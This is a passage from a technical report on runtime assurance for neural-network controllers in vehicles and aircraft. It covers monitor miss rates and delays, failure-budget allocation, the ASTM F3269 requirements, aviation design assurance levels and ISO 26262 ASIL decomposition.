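The inputs also affect each other, so a more cautious monitor can make the system less safe. If the engineer lowers the monitor's alarm threshold, m might fall to a third of its value while φ triples. The first branch would then shrink to 10⁻⁸, but the second would grow to 9.3×10⁻⁸ and the total to 1.3×10⁻⁷, over the limit.

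That result depends on using the same value of f for every takeover. A false alarm on a calm straight road is probably easier to handle than a real failure in a bend. If f were 3×10⁻⁵ after real failures and 3×10⁻⁷ after false alarms, the second branch would still come to 3.3×10⁻⁸, but real failures would now cause nine-tenths of it, even though false alarms would still trigger most takeovers.

### What makes a monitor miss

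A monitor can miss a failure by never raising the alarm, or by raising it too late. Let p be the probability that it never raises the alarm during a failure. Let D be the time from the start of the failure until the fallback has control, and L the time from the start of the failure until the plant leaves the recoverable set. Then

m = p + (1 − p) × P(D > L)

With p = 10⁻⁵ and a 2×10⁻⁵ chance of being late, m is 3×10⁻⁵, as in the example. D and L have to be measured together because a failure that develops suddenly leaves little time and may also be the hardest to recognise. Multiplying typical values for each could therefore greatly underestimate m.

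Undetected monitor breakdowns also count towards p. In the earlier example of a monitor tested every 100 hours, these breakdowns alone come to 17 times the allowance for m. Testing the monitor every two hours would reduce their contribution to 10⁻⁵, a third of the allowance.

Rare delays cause late alarms, so the average delay is a poor guide to how often they happen. Kaczmarek's *Verifiable Control and Calibrated Trust in Embodied Neuromorphic Agents for Safety-Critical Applications* describes a safety supervisor for a lunar rover whose monitoring and override logic took 0.35 milliseconds per cycle at the median and 0.48 at the 99th percentile. One cycle in a hundred took longer than that, and an m of 3×10⁻⁵ depends on the slowest few in 100,000. Computing time is unlikely to be the problem in this case, because it is small compared with the two seconds that one of the supervisor's rules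 requires before a predicted collision. It is also small compared with the possible age of the sensor data, since a lidar that scans ten times a second, like the one in the rover's training data, can supply a position that is already 100 milliseconds old.

Filtering the measurements adds further delay. Al-Eryani's monitor estimates the state from a window of recent samples, so its estimate describes the network as it was at the start of the window. Al-Eryani also points out that adjusting the trigger to avoid false alarms leaves less time to react. The plant has to get closer to danger before the alarm sounds, which shortens L.

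One remedy is to design for the worst delay. *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (2023) does this for shields, which are monitors that overwrite dangerous commands. The method models the choice of commands as a game in which the shield receives the state only after a fixed maximum delay, and it permits only commands that keep the system safe despite that delay. If the model used in the game is correct, delays within the maximum add nothing to m. The engineer still has to show how often the real delay exceeds the maximum.

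### Calculating the miss rate from the detector's errors

Measuring p directly means repeatedly putting the system in danger and counting how often the monitor fails to raise an alarm. In *Compositional Probabilistic Analysis of Temporal Properties Over Stochastic Detectors*, Ruchkin, Sokolsky and colleagues (2020) showed how to calculate a monitor's miss rate from the errors of the detector that feeds it, which are much easier to count.

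The test case is an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline by sonar. Once a second, a detector reports that the pipeline is visible, that it is not visible, or that the reading is inconclusive. If the vehicle loses the pipeline for too long, it should surface and wait for a ship, because it might otherwise drift into a busy area and collide with something on the way up. The monitor raises the alarm when one reading is "not visible" or "inconclusive" and the next d readings are all "not visible".

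Let e be the probability that the detector reports a pipeline when there is none, and u the probability that it can't tell when there is none. Once the vehicle has really lost the pipeline, the alarm requires d + 1 suitable readings in a row, and the first of them may be a "can't tell". The miss rate is therefore

1 − (1 − e)(1 − e − u)ᵈ

The multiplication assumes that each reading depends only on whether the pipeline is visible at that moment, and that an error in one reading does not change the probability of an error in the next.

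For e = 0.1, u = 0 and d = 10, the formula gives a miss rate of 1 − 0.9¹¹, or 69%. (Ruchkin and colleagues print 65% in their discussion, which is the value for ten readings instead of eleven.) Reducing e to 0.01 lowers the miss rate to about 10%. To reach 3×10⁻⁵, the detector would have to make fewer than three such errors per million readings. The high miss rate surprised Ruchkin and colleagues, who suggest either improving the detector or relaxing the rule, for instance to two readings out of three.

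They tested the method on 73 simulated missions lasting 7.7 hours in total, with a detector whose error rate they had set to 0.1. For values of d from 2 to 30, the calculated miss rates were typically off by 0.015. Counting the monitor's actual misses gave an error of 0.013, but the calculation needed no data from the monitor. When data was scarce, the calculation was more accurate than counting. An error of 0.015 is acceptable for comparing designs early on, but it is 500 times the m in the worked allocation.

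They then deliberately broke the second assumption by making errors persist from one reading to the next. With the strongest persistence, the formula gave a miss rate more than 0.1 higher than direct counting did. That error is on the safe side, but only because this monitor needs a long run of correct readings, and such runs are more common when errors cluster. For a monitor that needs just one correct reading, the formula would underestimate the miss rate. If such a monitor raises the alarm when any of five readings shows the danger, and each reading misses it one time in ten, independent errors would make all five miss together once in 100,000 cases, well within the budget. But if an error in the first reading always persists through the other four, all five miss together once in ten cases.

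The formula gives the miss rate for one window of readings, but a lost vehicle stays lost and the monitor keeps checking, so this rate can't be used directly as m. With e = 0.1 and independent errors, the monitor takes about 22 seconds on average after the loss to get its first run of eleven correct readings, and in about a third of cases it still has not raised an alarm by then. Much of the 69% is therefore late detection, and how much of it counts as a miss depends on how long the vehicle can safely stay lost.

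### Proving that a monitor misses nothing

If engineers have a full probability model of the system and its sensors, they can check the monitor against every possible sequence of readings. Van der Maas and Junges (2025), in *Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models*, do this for hidden Markov models, in which the system moves between states with known probabilities and the monitor receives only readings that may not identify the state. Their method constructs a monitor and searches for a sequence on which it would fail to raise an alarm when it should. If there is one, the method uses it to correct the monitor and searches again. The search is hard in the worst case (the problem is coNP-complete), but their prototype produced monitors that were provably correct on 10²² sequences.

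In their small example, a car can be on dry road, on ice or off the road, and its sensor can't tell ice from off-road. A correct monitor raises the alarm when the probability that the car is off the road, given the readings so far, exceeds 25%. After "dry, icy, icy" that probability is 13/22, or 59%, so the monitor raises the alarm. After "dry, icy" it is 10%, so the monitor correctly stays silent, although one car in ten with those readings has already left the road. A proof that the monitor never misses a required alarm therefore doesn't mean that m is zero. Engineers can calculate m from the same model, but only as accurately as they know the model's probabilities. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, van der Maas and colleagues, 2026) addresses how to learn such a model.

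### Calibrating on recorded faults

In *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023) bound the miss probability without a probability model and connect the bound to a controller that always keeps a fallback available. They consider vehicles that use a neural network to estimate their position from camera images. In one simulation, an airliner taxied along a runway using a network trained on clear mornings. When it started to rain, the network's estimates immediately got worse, and the aircraft ran off the runway in all 20 runs.

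The controller plans two sequences of commands at every step. The normal sequence uses the camera. The fallback uses only measurements that don't depend on the network, such as speed, and must end in a set of states where the vehicle can stay safe without the camera. Both sequences start with the same command, so the fallback is still available at the next step. This works as long as the camera estimate stays within a chosen tolerance until the monitor raises the alarm. An estimate outside the tolerance is a fault.

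The monitor uses an anomaly score, which is any number meant to rise when the network's input looks unfamiliar. It can be a poor score, in which case the monitor raises more false alarms but the guarantee still holds. Sinha and colleagues collect runs in which they know the vehicle's true position, and for every run with a fault they record the score at the moment the fault began. In operation, the monitor compares the current score with these recorded scores. It stays silent only if the current score is lower than nearly all of them, where a chosen number δ determines how many "nearly all" is. This technique is called conformal prediction, and it gives the bound

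P(miss, given a fault) ≤ δ + 1/(n + 1) + Δ

Here n is the number of recorded faults. Δ measures how much the distribution of situations at the start of a fault differs between the recorded runs and real operation. It is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions give to the same event.

This probability suits the budget because it is conditional on a fault. It is paired with the fault rate, which may be higher than the rate at which the controller would cause the hazard. The same expression bounds the probability that the vehicle breaks a safety constraint during a run, if we also assume that the recorded runs are independent, disturbances stay within known limits, the fallback's measurements are always accurate, and a safe fallback plan exists at the start.

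Because of the 1/(n + 1) term, a small m requires many recorded faults: more than 33,000 for a bound of 3×10⁻⁵. With fewer, the monitor can keep the guarantee only by raising the alarm all the time. If faults occurred once in 1,000 hours, collecting 33,000 of them would take 33 million hours of operation, or about 3,800 years for one vehicle.

Engineers can provoke faults in a simulator instead, but then Δ matters. Sinha and colleagues prove that Δ is zero if the environment stays the same and the recorded runs used the same controller with a monitor that had access to the ground truth. They write that otherwise nobody can bound Δ tightly without further assumptions. A difference of 1 in 10,000 between simulated and real faults would be more than three times the allowance for m.

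In their taxiing simulations, the method needed far fewer samples than the network's original training and raised few false alarms. They also simulated a drone whose camera failed during landing. Their controller, which had a fallback plan, aborted the landing and flew away, while a controller without one crashed. The drone had a perfect monitor in these runs, so the result is evidence about the fallback, not about m.

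### From error rates to the risk of a mission

Kaczmarek's *A neuromorphic safety monitor for verifiable runtime assurance in stochastic control loops*, published in *Neurocomputing* in 2026, deals with detection errors and delay together. As Al-Eryani describes it, the method treats the monitor as an imperfect sensor with a measured miss rate, false-alarm rate and delay distribution, and derives an upper bound on the probability of failure over a limited time. The time must be limited because, at any constant failure rate above zero, a failure eventually becomes almost certain.

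The budget formula leads to an elementary bound from the same kinds of measurement. For a mission of H hours,

P(hazard) ≤ H × [λ(p + (1 − p) × P(D > L)) + (λ + φ)f + s]

With the figures from the worked allocation, the chance of the hazard during a ten-hour mission is at most about one in a million. Every input must describe that mission's conditions. For example, a delay distribution measured on a lightly loaded computer would not apply to a mission that keeps the computer busy.

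Al-Eryani objects that such bounds assume the monitor's errors are random, whereas an attacker's interference has no rate. Al-Eryani proves that an attacker who controls enough of the measurements can make a safe course of events and an unsafe one look identical, so any monitor that relies on those measurements must either miss the unsafe one or raise a false alarm on the safe one. With noise-free measurements, a monitor can withstand an attacker who controls q channels only if it could still work out the safety-relevant quantities with any 2q channels removed. In a simulated network of six cells, the monitor could tolerate one corrupted channel when safety depended on the full state of the network, and three when it depended only on the total load. A small measured m does not protect against deliberate attack, so attack needs separate treatment wherever it is a realistic threat.

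A similar guarantee is possible for the false-alarm rate φ. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) describes a monitor that gathers evidence against a learned barrier function while the system runs and raises an alarm when it has enough. If the barrier function is valid, the probability of a false alarm stays below a limit chosen in advance. Gathering evidence takes time, so the method can't also guarantee an immediate reaction.

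### Who sets the split, and why equal shares are rarely best

The safety authority or standard usually sets T according to the severity of the hazard and leaves the split to the company that builds the vehicle. The company's safety engineers propose the shares early, often before the parts exist, and pass them to suppliers as requirements. If a supplier can't meet its share, the engineers have to make up the difference elsewhere in the budget. For an aircraft, the authority then reviews the whole argument.

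The worked allocation gives the three branches nearly equal shares, which keeps the arithmetic simple, but reducing risk may cost much more in one branch than in another. Suppose each tenfold reduction in branch i's risk costs a fixed amount, cᵢ. The total cost is lowest when the last dollar spent on each branch removes the same amount of risk. This happens when each branch's share of T is proportional to its cᵢ, so equal shares are best only if the three costs are equal.

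Suppose a tenfold reduction in risk costs $1 million for missed failures, $2 million for fallback failures and $7 million for common causes. The cheapest way to divide a budget of 10⁻⁷ is then 10⁻⁸, 2×10⁻⁸ and 7×10⁻⁸ respectively, which costs about $1.3 million less than equal shares. Real costs are harder to separate, because a better controller reduces the risk in two branches at once, a new alarm threshold moves risk between them, and a second sensor may reduce both s and m.

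The available evidence also limits the split. A share of 10⁻⁸ for missed failures would require m = 10⁻⁵ at the same λ, which takes more than 100,000 recorded faults to support under the conformal method. An engineer with 1,000 recorded faults can't support an m below about 10⁻³, and needs a much better controller or a different monitor if the budget requires a lower value. For common causes there may be no failures to count, and the estimate of s then depends largely on engineering judgement. This is a good reason to give common causes a generous share, since if an estimate of 3×10⁻⁸ is ten times too low, the true value is three times the entire budget.

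## What does ASTM F3269 ask of each part?

ASTM F3269, an industry standard for runtime assurance in aircraft, lists the parts a designer has to build and what each one must do. The budget formula requires a number for every part of the system, but the standard contains almost no numbers. How rigorously the designer must build each part depends on a separate safety assessment.

### From drones to aircraft systems

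ASTM International publishes voluntary technical standards. Its first edition of F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2017), covered only how drones fly. The committee also wrote the current edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), with drones in mind, but it may also apply to parts of crewed aircraft and to ground systems. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who worked on the revision, explain in their account of it, *ASTM F3269*, that the plant can also be something smaller than an aircraft, such as its propulsion system.

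The definition of the untrusted part also widened. In 2017 it covered software whose behaviour is hard to predict. It now covers any software or hardware that hasn't gone through aviation's accepted development processes, including a car component with years of good service but no aviation paperwork. A neural controller fits both definitions.

According to ASTM's comparison of the two editions, the 2021 edition dropped the 2017 recommendation to keep the fallback's commands as simple as practicable. This is surprising because simplicity is a large part of the reason for trusting a fallback.

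The 2021 edition is still current. ASTM (2026) listed it, with no successor, in the May 2026 contents of its aerospace volume. Regulators do not seem to have formally accepted it. The FAA can publicly announce that it accepts an ASTM standard as a way of meeting a rule, as it did for a drone identification standard in *Acceptable means of compliance; notice of availability*, but there appears to be no such notice for F3269. The 2021 edition also dropped the 2017 edition's statement that the standard was expected to become an acceptable means of compliance. A company that follows F3269 therefore probably still has to persuade the authority, case by case, that doing so meets the rules.

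### What each part has to do

In F3269, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" only a recommendation. The difference matters most for the neural controller, which ASTM would call a *complex function*. The designer should make sure it works as intended and should not use runtime assurance to make up for a bad design. But F3269 has no requirement for the quality of the controller itself and puts no limit on λ, so a company could ignore this advice and still comply.

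The monitor and the fallback may use only *assured* data, meaning data backed by enough evidence of rigor. Much sensor data is unassured, so the designer must include an *input manager* to check it. The input manager must reject, correct or mark impossible values. ASTM gives the example of a compass heading stored as a 32-bit number, which can take billions of values, although only those from 0 to 360 make sense. The input manager must also check that the data are consistent, for instance by comparing independent measurements with a model of how they should change together, and report the accuracy and delay of the data it passes on. Combining several poor sensors into a better estimate is optional.

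A range check catches broken data much better than plausible but wrong data. For example, a heading of 90 degrees passes even if the aircraft is flying north. ASTM F3269 also doesn't require the monitor to use different sensors from the neural controller, so a design could comply and still have a high common-cause failure rate.

The monitor must continuously watch the controller's output, the command that reaches the plant, the plant itself, or some combination of these. It must detect behaviour that indicates the system will leave its safe state. ASTM states this requirement absolutely, with no permitted miss probability. The only error rate it mentions for the monitor is the false-alarm rate, which the designer *should* specify and keep acceptable. So φ is the only quantity in the budget formula that is given a value, and the designer chooses that value.

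A designer may use several monitors based on different methods. If the monitors might disagree, the design must include an arbitrator to choose between their recommendations. If there are several fallbacks, the monitor must have a priority scheme for choosing one. The monitor must also be able to return control to the neural controller, and the designer should prevent the rapid switching that this can cause.

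Only the monitor may control the switch, and exactly one source must supply the output at any time. The designer must also prevent harmful jolts when control passes from one source to another. These rules suit a Simplex switch but are harder to apply to the filters in Hobbs and colleagues' work, because a command adjusted by a filter comes from neither the neural controller alone nor a separate fallback.

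The fallback must have its output ready when the monitor selects it, and must keep the system within its safe limits. Here, too, the standard sets an absolute requirement, whereas the budget uses a probability, f. The standard recommends but does not require that the fallback signal the monitor when it cannot work, although without that signal the monitor could give control to a fallback that has already failed. A more general requirement to detect and handle failures of the parts partly addresses this problem.

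The fallback doesn't always have to save the aircraft. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a German study of cargo drones in which the monitor enforces a geofence, a boundary around the area where the drone may fly. If the drone crosses the boundary, the system ends the flight to keep the drone from reaching a populated area. In this case, the "larger system" that has to stay safe is the whole operation, including people on the ground.

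### Coverage and timing

The designer has to work out under which conditions the protection holds, and must make sure that the system operates only under those conditions. ASTM calls them the *coverage* and defines them with sets:

coverage = (F₁ ∪ F₂ ∪ …) ∩ (M₁ ∪ M₂ ∪ …)

F₁ is the set of conditions in which the designer can show in advance that the first fallback keeps the system safe, and M₁ is the set of conditions in which the first monitor can detect misbehaviour. Every operating condition must be in at least one fallback's set and at least one monitor's set.

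Suppose a drone can hover safely in winds up to 10 m/s, and has a parachute that works in winds up to 15 m/s but only from at least 40 metres up. Its monitor works above 10 metres and in winds up to 12 m/s. At 30 metres in an 11 m/s wind, the monitor works but neither fallback does, so the drone must not fly there. At 60 metres in the same wind, the drone is covered, but only by the parachute, so triggering a hover would be a mistake. Nagarajan and colleagues therefore require a monitor that can trigger a *suitable* fallback, a condition missing from the formula.

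Time outside the coverage uses up the budget quickly. If the drone spends one minute in every 1,000 hours outside the coverage, and the neural controller fails no more often there than elsewhere, about 1.7×10⁻⁵ of its failures happen without protection. That is more than half of the worked allocation's m of 3×10⁻⁵. A controller probably fails more often in strong wind, which would make the fraction larger.

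The designer must set two limits. Runtime assurance has failed if the system crosses the outer limit, called the *predefined bounds*. The fallback takes over at the inner limit, called the *trigger threshold*. The gap between them must allow for every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery, and the designer must quantify these delays. The 2017 edition listed them separately: the delay in the inputs, the time to decide, the time before the fallback begins to act, and the time it needs to finish.

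The car approaching an obstacle at 20 m/s had a trigger threshold of 36.4 metres with a check every 0.1 seconds and no other delay. If the sensor data are already 0.1 seconds old and the brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond, the total delay is 0.4 seconds and the threshold rises to 45.7 metres. ASTM sets no maximum delay and no minimum safety margin, so the designer has to justify both.

### Assurance levels instead of probabilities

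F3269 requires the designer to develop the input manager, monitor, switch and fallback to the assurance level in the specification of the larger system. It doesn't divide the failure budget among the parts. A safety assessment sets the assurance level, and ASTM refers designers to guides for that assessment such as SAE's ARP4754A, since succeeded by ARP4754B. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) explains that the level depends on how severe the loss of the function would be and on any protection the architecture provides. According to Nagarajan and colleagues, the parts that constrain the neural controller need the same level as the function it performs, so if that function needs level A, the monitor and fallback do too.

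For design faults, these levels take the place of failure probabilities. EASA, the European aviation regulator, explained in reply to an Airbus comment on a proposed rule change that, for mistakes made during development, a safety objective such as "extremely improbable" translates into a level of confidence in the development process.

The aviation authorities of Brazil, Europe, the US and Canada are even stricter in their Certification Management Team's *Interpretation harmonization addressing Common Modes Errors in Critical Systems in Large Aircraft*. A company may include development errors in a fault tree but must not assign them numerical probabilities. The company should list which errors a monitor would catch and which it would miss, without turning the list into a percentage.

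This is a problem for the failure budget, because a neural controller's errors and its monitor's blind spots are design faults. Engineers can use the product λm to compare designs, but under this approach they couldn't enter it in a fault tree to show that a large aircraft is safe. They can still assign probabilities to hardware failures. The four authorities wrote their guidance for catastrophic failures of large transport aircraft and take no position on other types, so a drone maker may have more freedom.

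They also expect a company both to reduce the number of development errors and to design the system to tolerate those that remain, and they don't accept one in place of the other. F3269 offers runtime assurance as an alternative to design-time assurance. These two positions are hard to reconcile for a neural controller with no development assurance at all.

### The grade left for a neural controller

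ARP4754 allows some parts of a system to have a lower level than the function they serve. *Assignment of Design Assurance Levels* (Beland, 2008) presented the rules for this while a committee was drafting ARP4754A. The rules start from a *functional failure set*, which is a set of one or more parts, called members, whose combined misbehaviour leads to the failure condition.

In a runtime assurance system, the first two branches of the budget give three such sets: controller and monitor, controller and fallback, and, after a false alarm, monitor and fallback. The switch can form a set by itself if its failure alone could be catastrophic.

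If the members of a set are independent, the engineers can choose between two options:

| Failure condition | Option 1 | Option 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | one member at A, the others at least C | two members at B, the others at least C |
| Hazardous | one member at B, the others at least D | two members at C, the others at least D |
| Major | one member at C, no fixed minimum for the others | two members at D, no fixed minimum for the others |

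The "other" members also need at least the level that matches the harm their own errors could cause. If the members aren't independent, no member's level can be reduced, and for a catastrophic condition they all need level A. ISO 26262 has a comparable scheme for cars, called ASIL decomposition, with its own rules.

Beland sums up the options as "DALgebra", in which A equals A plus C or B plus B, but warns against taking it too far. Engineers must still integrate the parts at level A, even if two of them are at level B. They also can't keep splitting a level A function until four level D parts serve it.

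The members can be independent in two ways. *Functional independence* means they do different things under different requirements, so one mistaken requirement is less likely to affect both. *Item development independence* means their hardware or software was designed separately, which protects against shared errors in code or design tools. If two teams write separate programs from the same wrong specification, the programs have item development independence, but both will be wrong. The Certification Management Team doesn't accept a reworded requirement as a different function, and recommends a simpler or more limited behaviour for the alternative.

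A company can make a good case that its monitor is functionally independent of the neural controller, because the monitor only checks whether the fallback could still recover the aircraft, while the controller flies the mission. The company still has to show that no single development error could affect both or prevent the monitor's response from working.

For a catastrophic condition, the neural controller then needs at least level C, and the monitor and fallback need level A. The second option would require level B for both the controller and the monitor, which is harder for the network to meet.

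Level C is a smaller concession than it sounds. *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025) gives the number of objectives that software has to meet under DO-178C, aviation's software standard:

| Level | Objectives |
|---|---|
| A | 71 |
| B | 69 |
| C | 62 |
| D | 26 |

Moving from A to C removes only nine objectives, while moving from C to D removes 36. The objectives also suit neural networks badly. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, points out that engineers can't trace anything in a network's source code to a requirement. They also can't rely on the usual measure of how much code their tests have run. One test runs nearly all of a typical network's code whatever the input, so engineers learn little from the measure about untested situations.

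F3269 therefore allows a controller with no assurance level, while the ARP4754 rules require at least level C if the failure could be catastrophic. Several things can narrow this gap. Nagarajan and colleagues note that a company can get partial credit for development assurance already done on the controller, and Beland notes that some classes of small aircraft may use lower levels. The required levels are also lower for less severe hazards. The worked allocation used the target for a hazardous condition. In that case, the monitor and fallback could be at level B and the neural controller at level D, which still has 26 objectives to meet.

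### Ground collision avoidance and a learning autopilot

ASTM's first example is automatic ground collision avoidance, the type of system that saved the F-16 over Arizona. The US Air Force has fielded it on its F-16s, and engineers have adapted it to light aircraft and to large and small drones. ASTM treats the pilot as the unassured function. A licence is some evidence of competence, but it doesn't cover every way a person can fail.

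Saves in service show that the monitor and fallback can work in real emergencies, which is better evidence than a simulation. But saves alone don't give the miss probability m, because estimating it also requires the number of crashes the system should have prevented but didn't. Even 20 saves with no misses would show only, with 95% confidence, that m is below about 14%.

The air force had also accepted the F-16 with a pilot before it fitted the system. If the monitor misses a collision, the pilot is no worse off than without a monitor. An aircraft flown by a neural controller that nobody would accept on its own depends much more heavily on the monitor, so the F-16's record is better evidence for the architecture than for using it with such a controller.

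Mike Vukas of the FAA contributed an example closer to a neural controller: an autopilot that continues to learn in flight. If it attempts an unsafe manoeuvre, the monitor switches to a conventional recovery function. As a second backup, the pilot can disengage the autopilot or take the yoke. The pilot thus protects against the automation's mistakes, the reverse of the arrangement in the F-16. This lowers the risk only if the pilot notices the problem in time, and a pilot who has watched the autopilot fly well for hours may be slow to react. Nagarajan and colleagues present the example as a design and report no failure rates for it.

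Cofer, of the avionics company Collins Aerospace, applied the 2017 edition to an aircraft taxiing with a neural network. The network estimated the centre line's position from camera images. Three monitors estimated it from GPS, conventional image processing and inertial sensors, and a selector used the monitor estimate with the highest confidence. The system could then let the aircraft continue, slow it down or stop it. Slowing down shortened the stopping distance and gave the estimates time to improve, which avoided some unnecessary stops on the runway.

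The team deliberately trained a network badly, using only morning images, and ran it at four in the afternoon. The monitor intervened and kept the aircraft safe. But Cofer asks whether engineers can always build a monitor and a backup that are easier to verify than the network. They probably can for taxiing, because GPS provides another way to find the centre line and stopping is usually safe. Whether they can is much less clear for a task such as recognising an unfamiliar obstacle, where the monitor might need a neural network too.

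### A neural controller under military rules

The US military assesses aircraft against MIL-HDBK-516C, a handbook of airworthiness criteria. In *Bridging the Gap*, Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues (2023) tested how well a neural controller with a filter that adjusts its commands would fit sections 14 and 15 of the handbook. Their abstract design had a neural controller, a filter, a component that sets the operating modes, and a recorder. They classed every function except the recorder's as safety-critical, including the neural controller's.

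Most of the relevant criteria caused no special difficulty. Two fitted badly:

- **Criterion 14.3.3** requires an evaluation of the software to eliminate its contribution to hazardous events. Rowanhill and colleagues considered it impractical to verify this completely for a neural controller.
- **Criterion 15.2.3** concerns the method of integration and requires a plan to verify every function. It raises the same problem, because the control function includes the network.

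The handbook assumes that engineers show the aircraft is safe by verifying the controller and the vehicle directly. Rowanhill and colleagues replaced this with an *assurance argument*, which breaks a claim down into smaller claims until each has evidence to support it. Every command passes through the filter, which releases only those that meet the safety constraints. The argument then needs evidence that the barrier functions describe those constraints correctly, that the filter can satisfy all the constraints at once, and that it finishes its calculation in time.

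They concluded that this could satisfy criterion 15.2.3 fully but 14.3.3 only in part, because the filter prevents only the hazards its constraints cover. A filter designed to avoid collisions, for example, wouldn't stop a neural controller from draining the battery.

The argument needs a stated total of 51 pieces of evidence, but the breakdown by type adds up to 54, plus one goal left to the builder. The largest group is 11 proofs and other mathematical analyses, and the rest includes checks of the simulation inputs, expert reviews and simulation results. Supporting the barrier functions alone requires validated models of the vehicle, limits on disturbances such as wind, and tests of unusual cases. None of the listed types is an estimate of how often the filter would fail.

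Rowanhill and colleagues did not have time to analyse other important parts of the handbook, including sections 4 and 6, which cover systems and control behaviour. They also specified the evidence their argument needs but did not collect it for a real aircraft, so a project that adopted the argument would still have to produce all of that evidence and convince the reviewers.

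## Can ASIL decomposition give a neural network the lower safety requirement?

ISO 26262 allows a carmaker to develop a neural controller under ordinary quality management, even for a function with the strictest safety grade (ASIL D), if a sufficiently independent monitor and fallback meet that grade in full. The monitor and fallback must then meet the safety requirement without any help from the network. Aviation's rules would still require the network to meet level C if the function's failure could be catastrophic. Engineers disagree about whether these grades apply to a network's mistakes at all.

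### One requirement becomes two

Car engineers start from a safety goal, such as not hitting a stationary obstacle, and give it an ASIL from A to D. Every requirement they derive from the goal inherits its ASIL, and so does the hardware or software that implements the requirement. *ASIL decomposition* is a way to lower these inherited grades. The rules are in ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 9* (2011), published by the International Organization for Standardization. Engineers replace one requirement with two redundant ones and assign them to two sufficiently independent elements. Each new requirement must satisfy the original one by itself, and the two grades must come from a fixed list, which the current 2018 edition keeps:

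| Original grade | Permitted splits |
|---|---|
| ASIL D | C(D) + A(D), B(D) + B(D), or D(D) + QM(D) |
| ASIL C | B(C) + A(C), or C(C) + QM(C) |
| ASIL B | A(B) + A(B), or B(B) + QM(B) |

The letter outside the brackets sets how rigorously engineers must develop that element. The letter inside is the ASIL of the safety goal, kept because engineers must still integrate the two elements and review the safety work to that original ASIL. It stays the same if engineers split the requirement again, so C(D) becomes B(D) and A(D).

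Many designs that look redundant don't qualify for decomposition, because each requirement must be enough by itself to meet the safety goal. If one element avoids pedestrians and the other avoids vehicles, neither meets the goal of avoiding both, so neither can have a lower ASIL.

In a Simplex system, decomposition generally doesn't apply to the switch that selects between channels, so the switch keeps the original ASIL. Duplicating software doesn't normally justify a lower ASIL either, because both copies contain the same design faults.

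### Why the grades are not probabilities

The permitted splits are easy to remember if QM counts as 0, A as 1, B as 2, C as 3 and D as 4, because the parts of each split then add up to the original grade. This looks like adding exponents, which would be the same as multiplying probabilities, with each grade worth perhaps a factor of ten.

That claim is not in ISO 26262. *Ensuring Trustworthiness of AI-Enhanced Embedded Systems* (Scholz, Schäfer and colleagues, 2025) explains that the standard sets no failure-rate targets for software. The ASIL determines which development methods are used to prevent or find systematic faults, such as coding guidelines, automatic code analysis, and fault injection (causing faults on purpose to see how the system responds). Splitting D into B and B relies on a judgement that two different designs, each developed with moderate care, are unlikely to contain faults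 that defeat both at once. It is not based on multiplying measured failure probabilities for the two designs.

Random hardware failures do have numerical targets, and decomposition doesn't change them. For an ASIL D goal, the usual target is fewer than 10⁻⁸ violations per hour. A carmaker that chooses B(D) + B(D) still has to meet this target for the whole system, and can't use the ASIL B figure of 10⁻⁷. Redundancy can help meet the target, but engineers have to show this with an ordinary fault-tree calculation. If the network's processor fails dangerously once in 100,000 hours, the rest of the system has to catch more than 99.9% of those failures.

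### A neural planner at QM(D)

Suppose a neural planner chooses a car's speed and path, and engineers assign ASIL D to the goal of not hitting a stationary obstacle. They choose the decomposition D(D) + QM(D). ISO recommends giving the higher grade to the safety mechanism because it is generally smaller and simpler than the function it protects. The engineers therefore assign QM(D) to the planner and D(D) to the monitor and braking fallback together.

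The monitor and fallback must now stop the car in time for every obstacle the goal covers, whatever the planner commands. A car at 130 km/h needs about 114 metres on a dry road and 169 metres on a wet one, by the earlier formula for a car approaching an obstacle with a check every 0.1 seconds. The monitor has to recognise obstacles from at least that far away, and engineers have to develop everything it uses for this with ASIL D rigor.

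Building a monitor that meets ASIL D by itself could be very hard, because it has to recognise objects on the road, which is one of the main jobs companies use neural networks for. If the monitor takes its list of obstacles from the planner's own perception software, neither the monitor nor the planner can detect an obstacle missing from that list, so the monitor can't meet the requirement by itself. If the monitor uses a separate neural network, engineers have to bring that network to ASIL D, which is harder than the problem they started with.

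Decomposition works better when a simple measurement can reveal the danger. Scholz and colleagues describe a network that replaces a physical sensor by estimating the angle of an electric motor's rotor from currents and voltages. Their test motor ran at up to 6,000 revolutions per minute, or 36 degrees per millisecond. A monitor with a few lines of ordinary code could reject any estimate that implies much faster rotation. It would need another check to catch an estimate that drifts slowly from the true angle.

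The fallback also has to be available when it's needed. ISO requires engineers to show adequate availability if switching an element off wouldn't prevent the hazard. If the planner switches off at 130 km/h, the car keeps moving, so a power fault that stops the planner must not also disable the brakes.

Under this split, ISO still requires engineers to allocate a safety requirement to the planner, although ordinary quality management can be enough for developing it. But lowering the planner's failure rate λ doesn't relax the requirement on the monitor and fallback. If engineers proved that the planner would cause a collision only once in 10,000 hours instead of once in 100, ISO's list would still require the monitor and fallback to meet ASIL D.

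Engineers also have to decompose each requirement separately. The car may have a second goal of not braking hard without reason, because a following car could hit it. A monitor that can only add braking can't stop a planner from braking for a shadow. The planner could therefore be at QM for the first goal but need a much higher grade for the second, unless another mechanism limits unnecessary braking. The monitor can also violate the second goal by braking hard on a false alarm.

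### The split in which the network needs ASIL B

With B(D) + B(D), the monitor and fallback need only ASIL B, but the network must also meet ASIL B. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025), which proposes monitors built from formal specifications, suggests pairing an AI component responsible for an ASIL D function with a monitor verified to a lower level such as ASIL B. ISO's list permits this pairing only if the AI component also reaches at least ASIL B. If the component is at QM, an ASIL B monitor supports only an ASIL B goal. The paper calls the component "complex, hard-to-verify", so ASIL B would be hard for it to meet.

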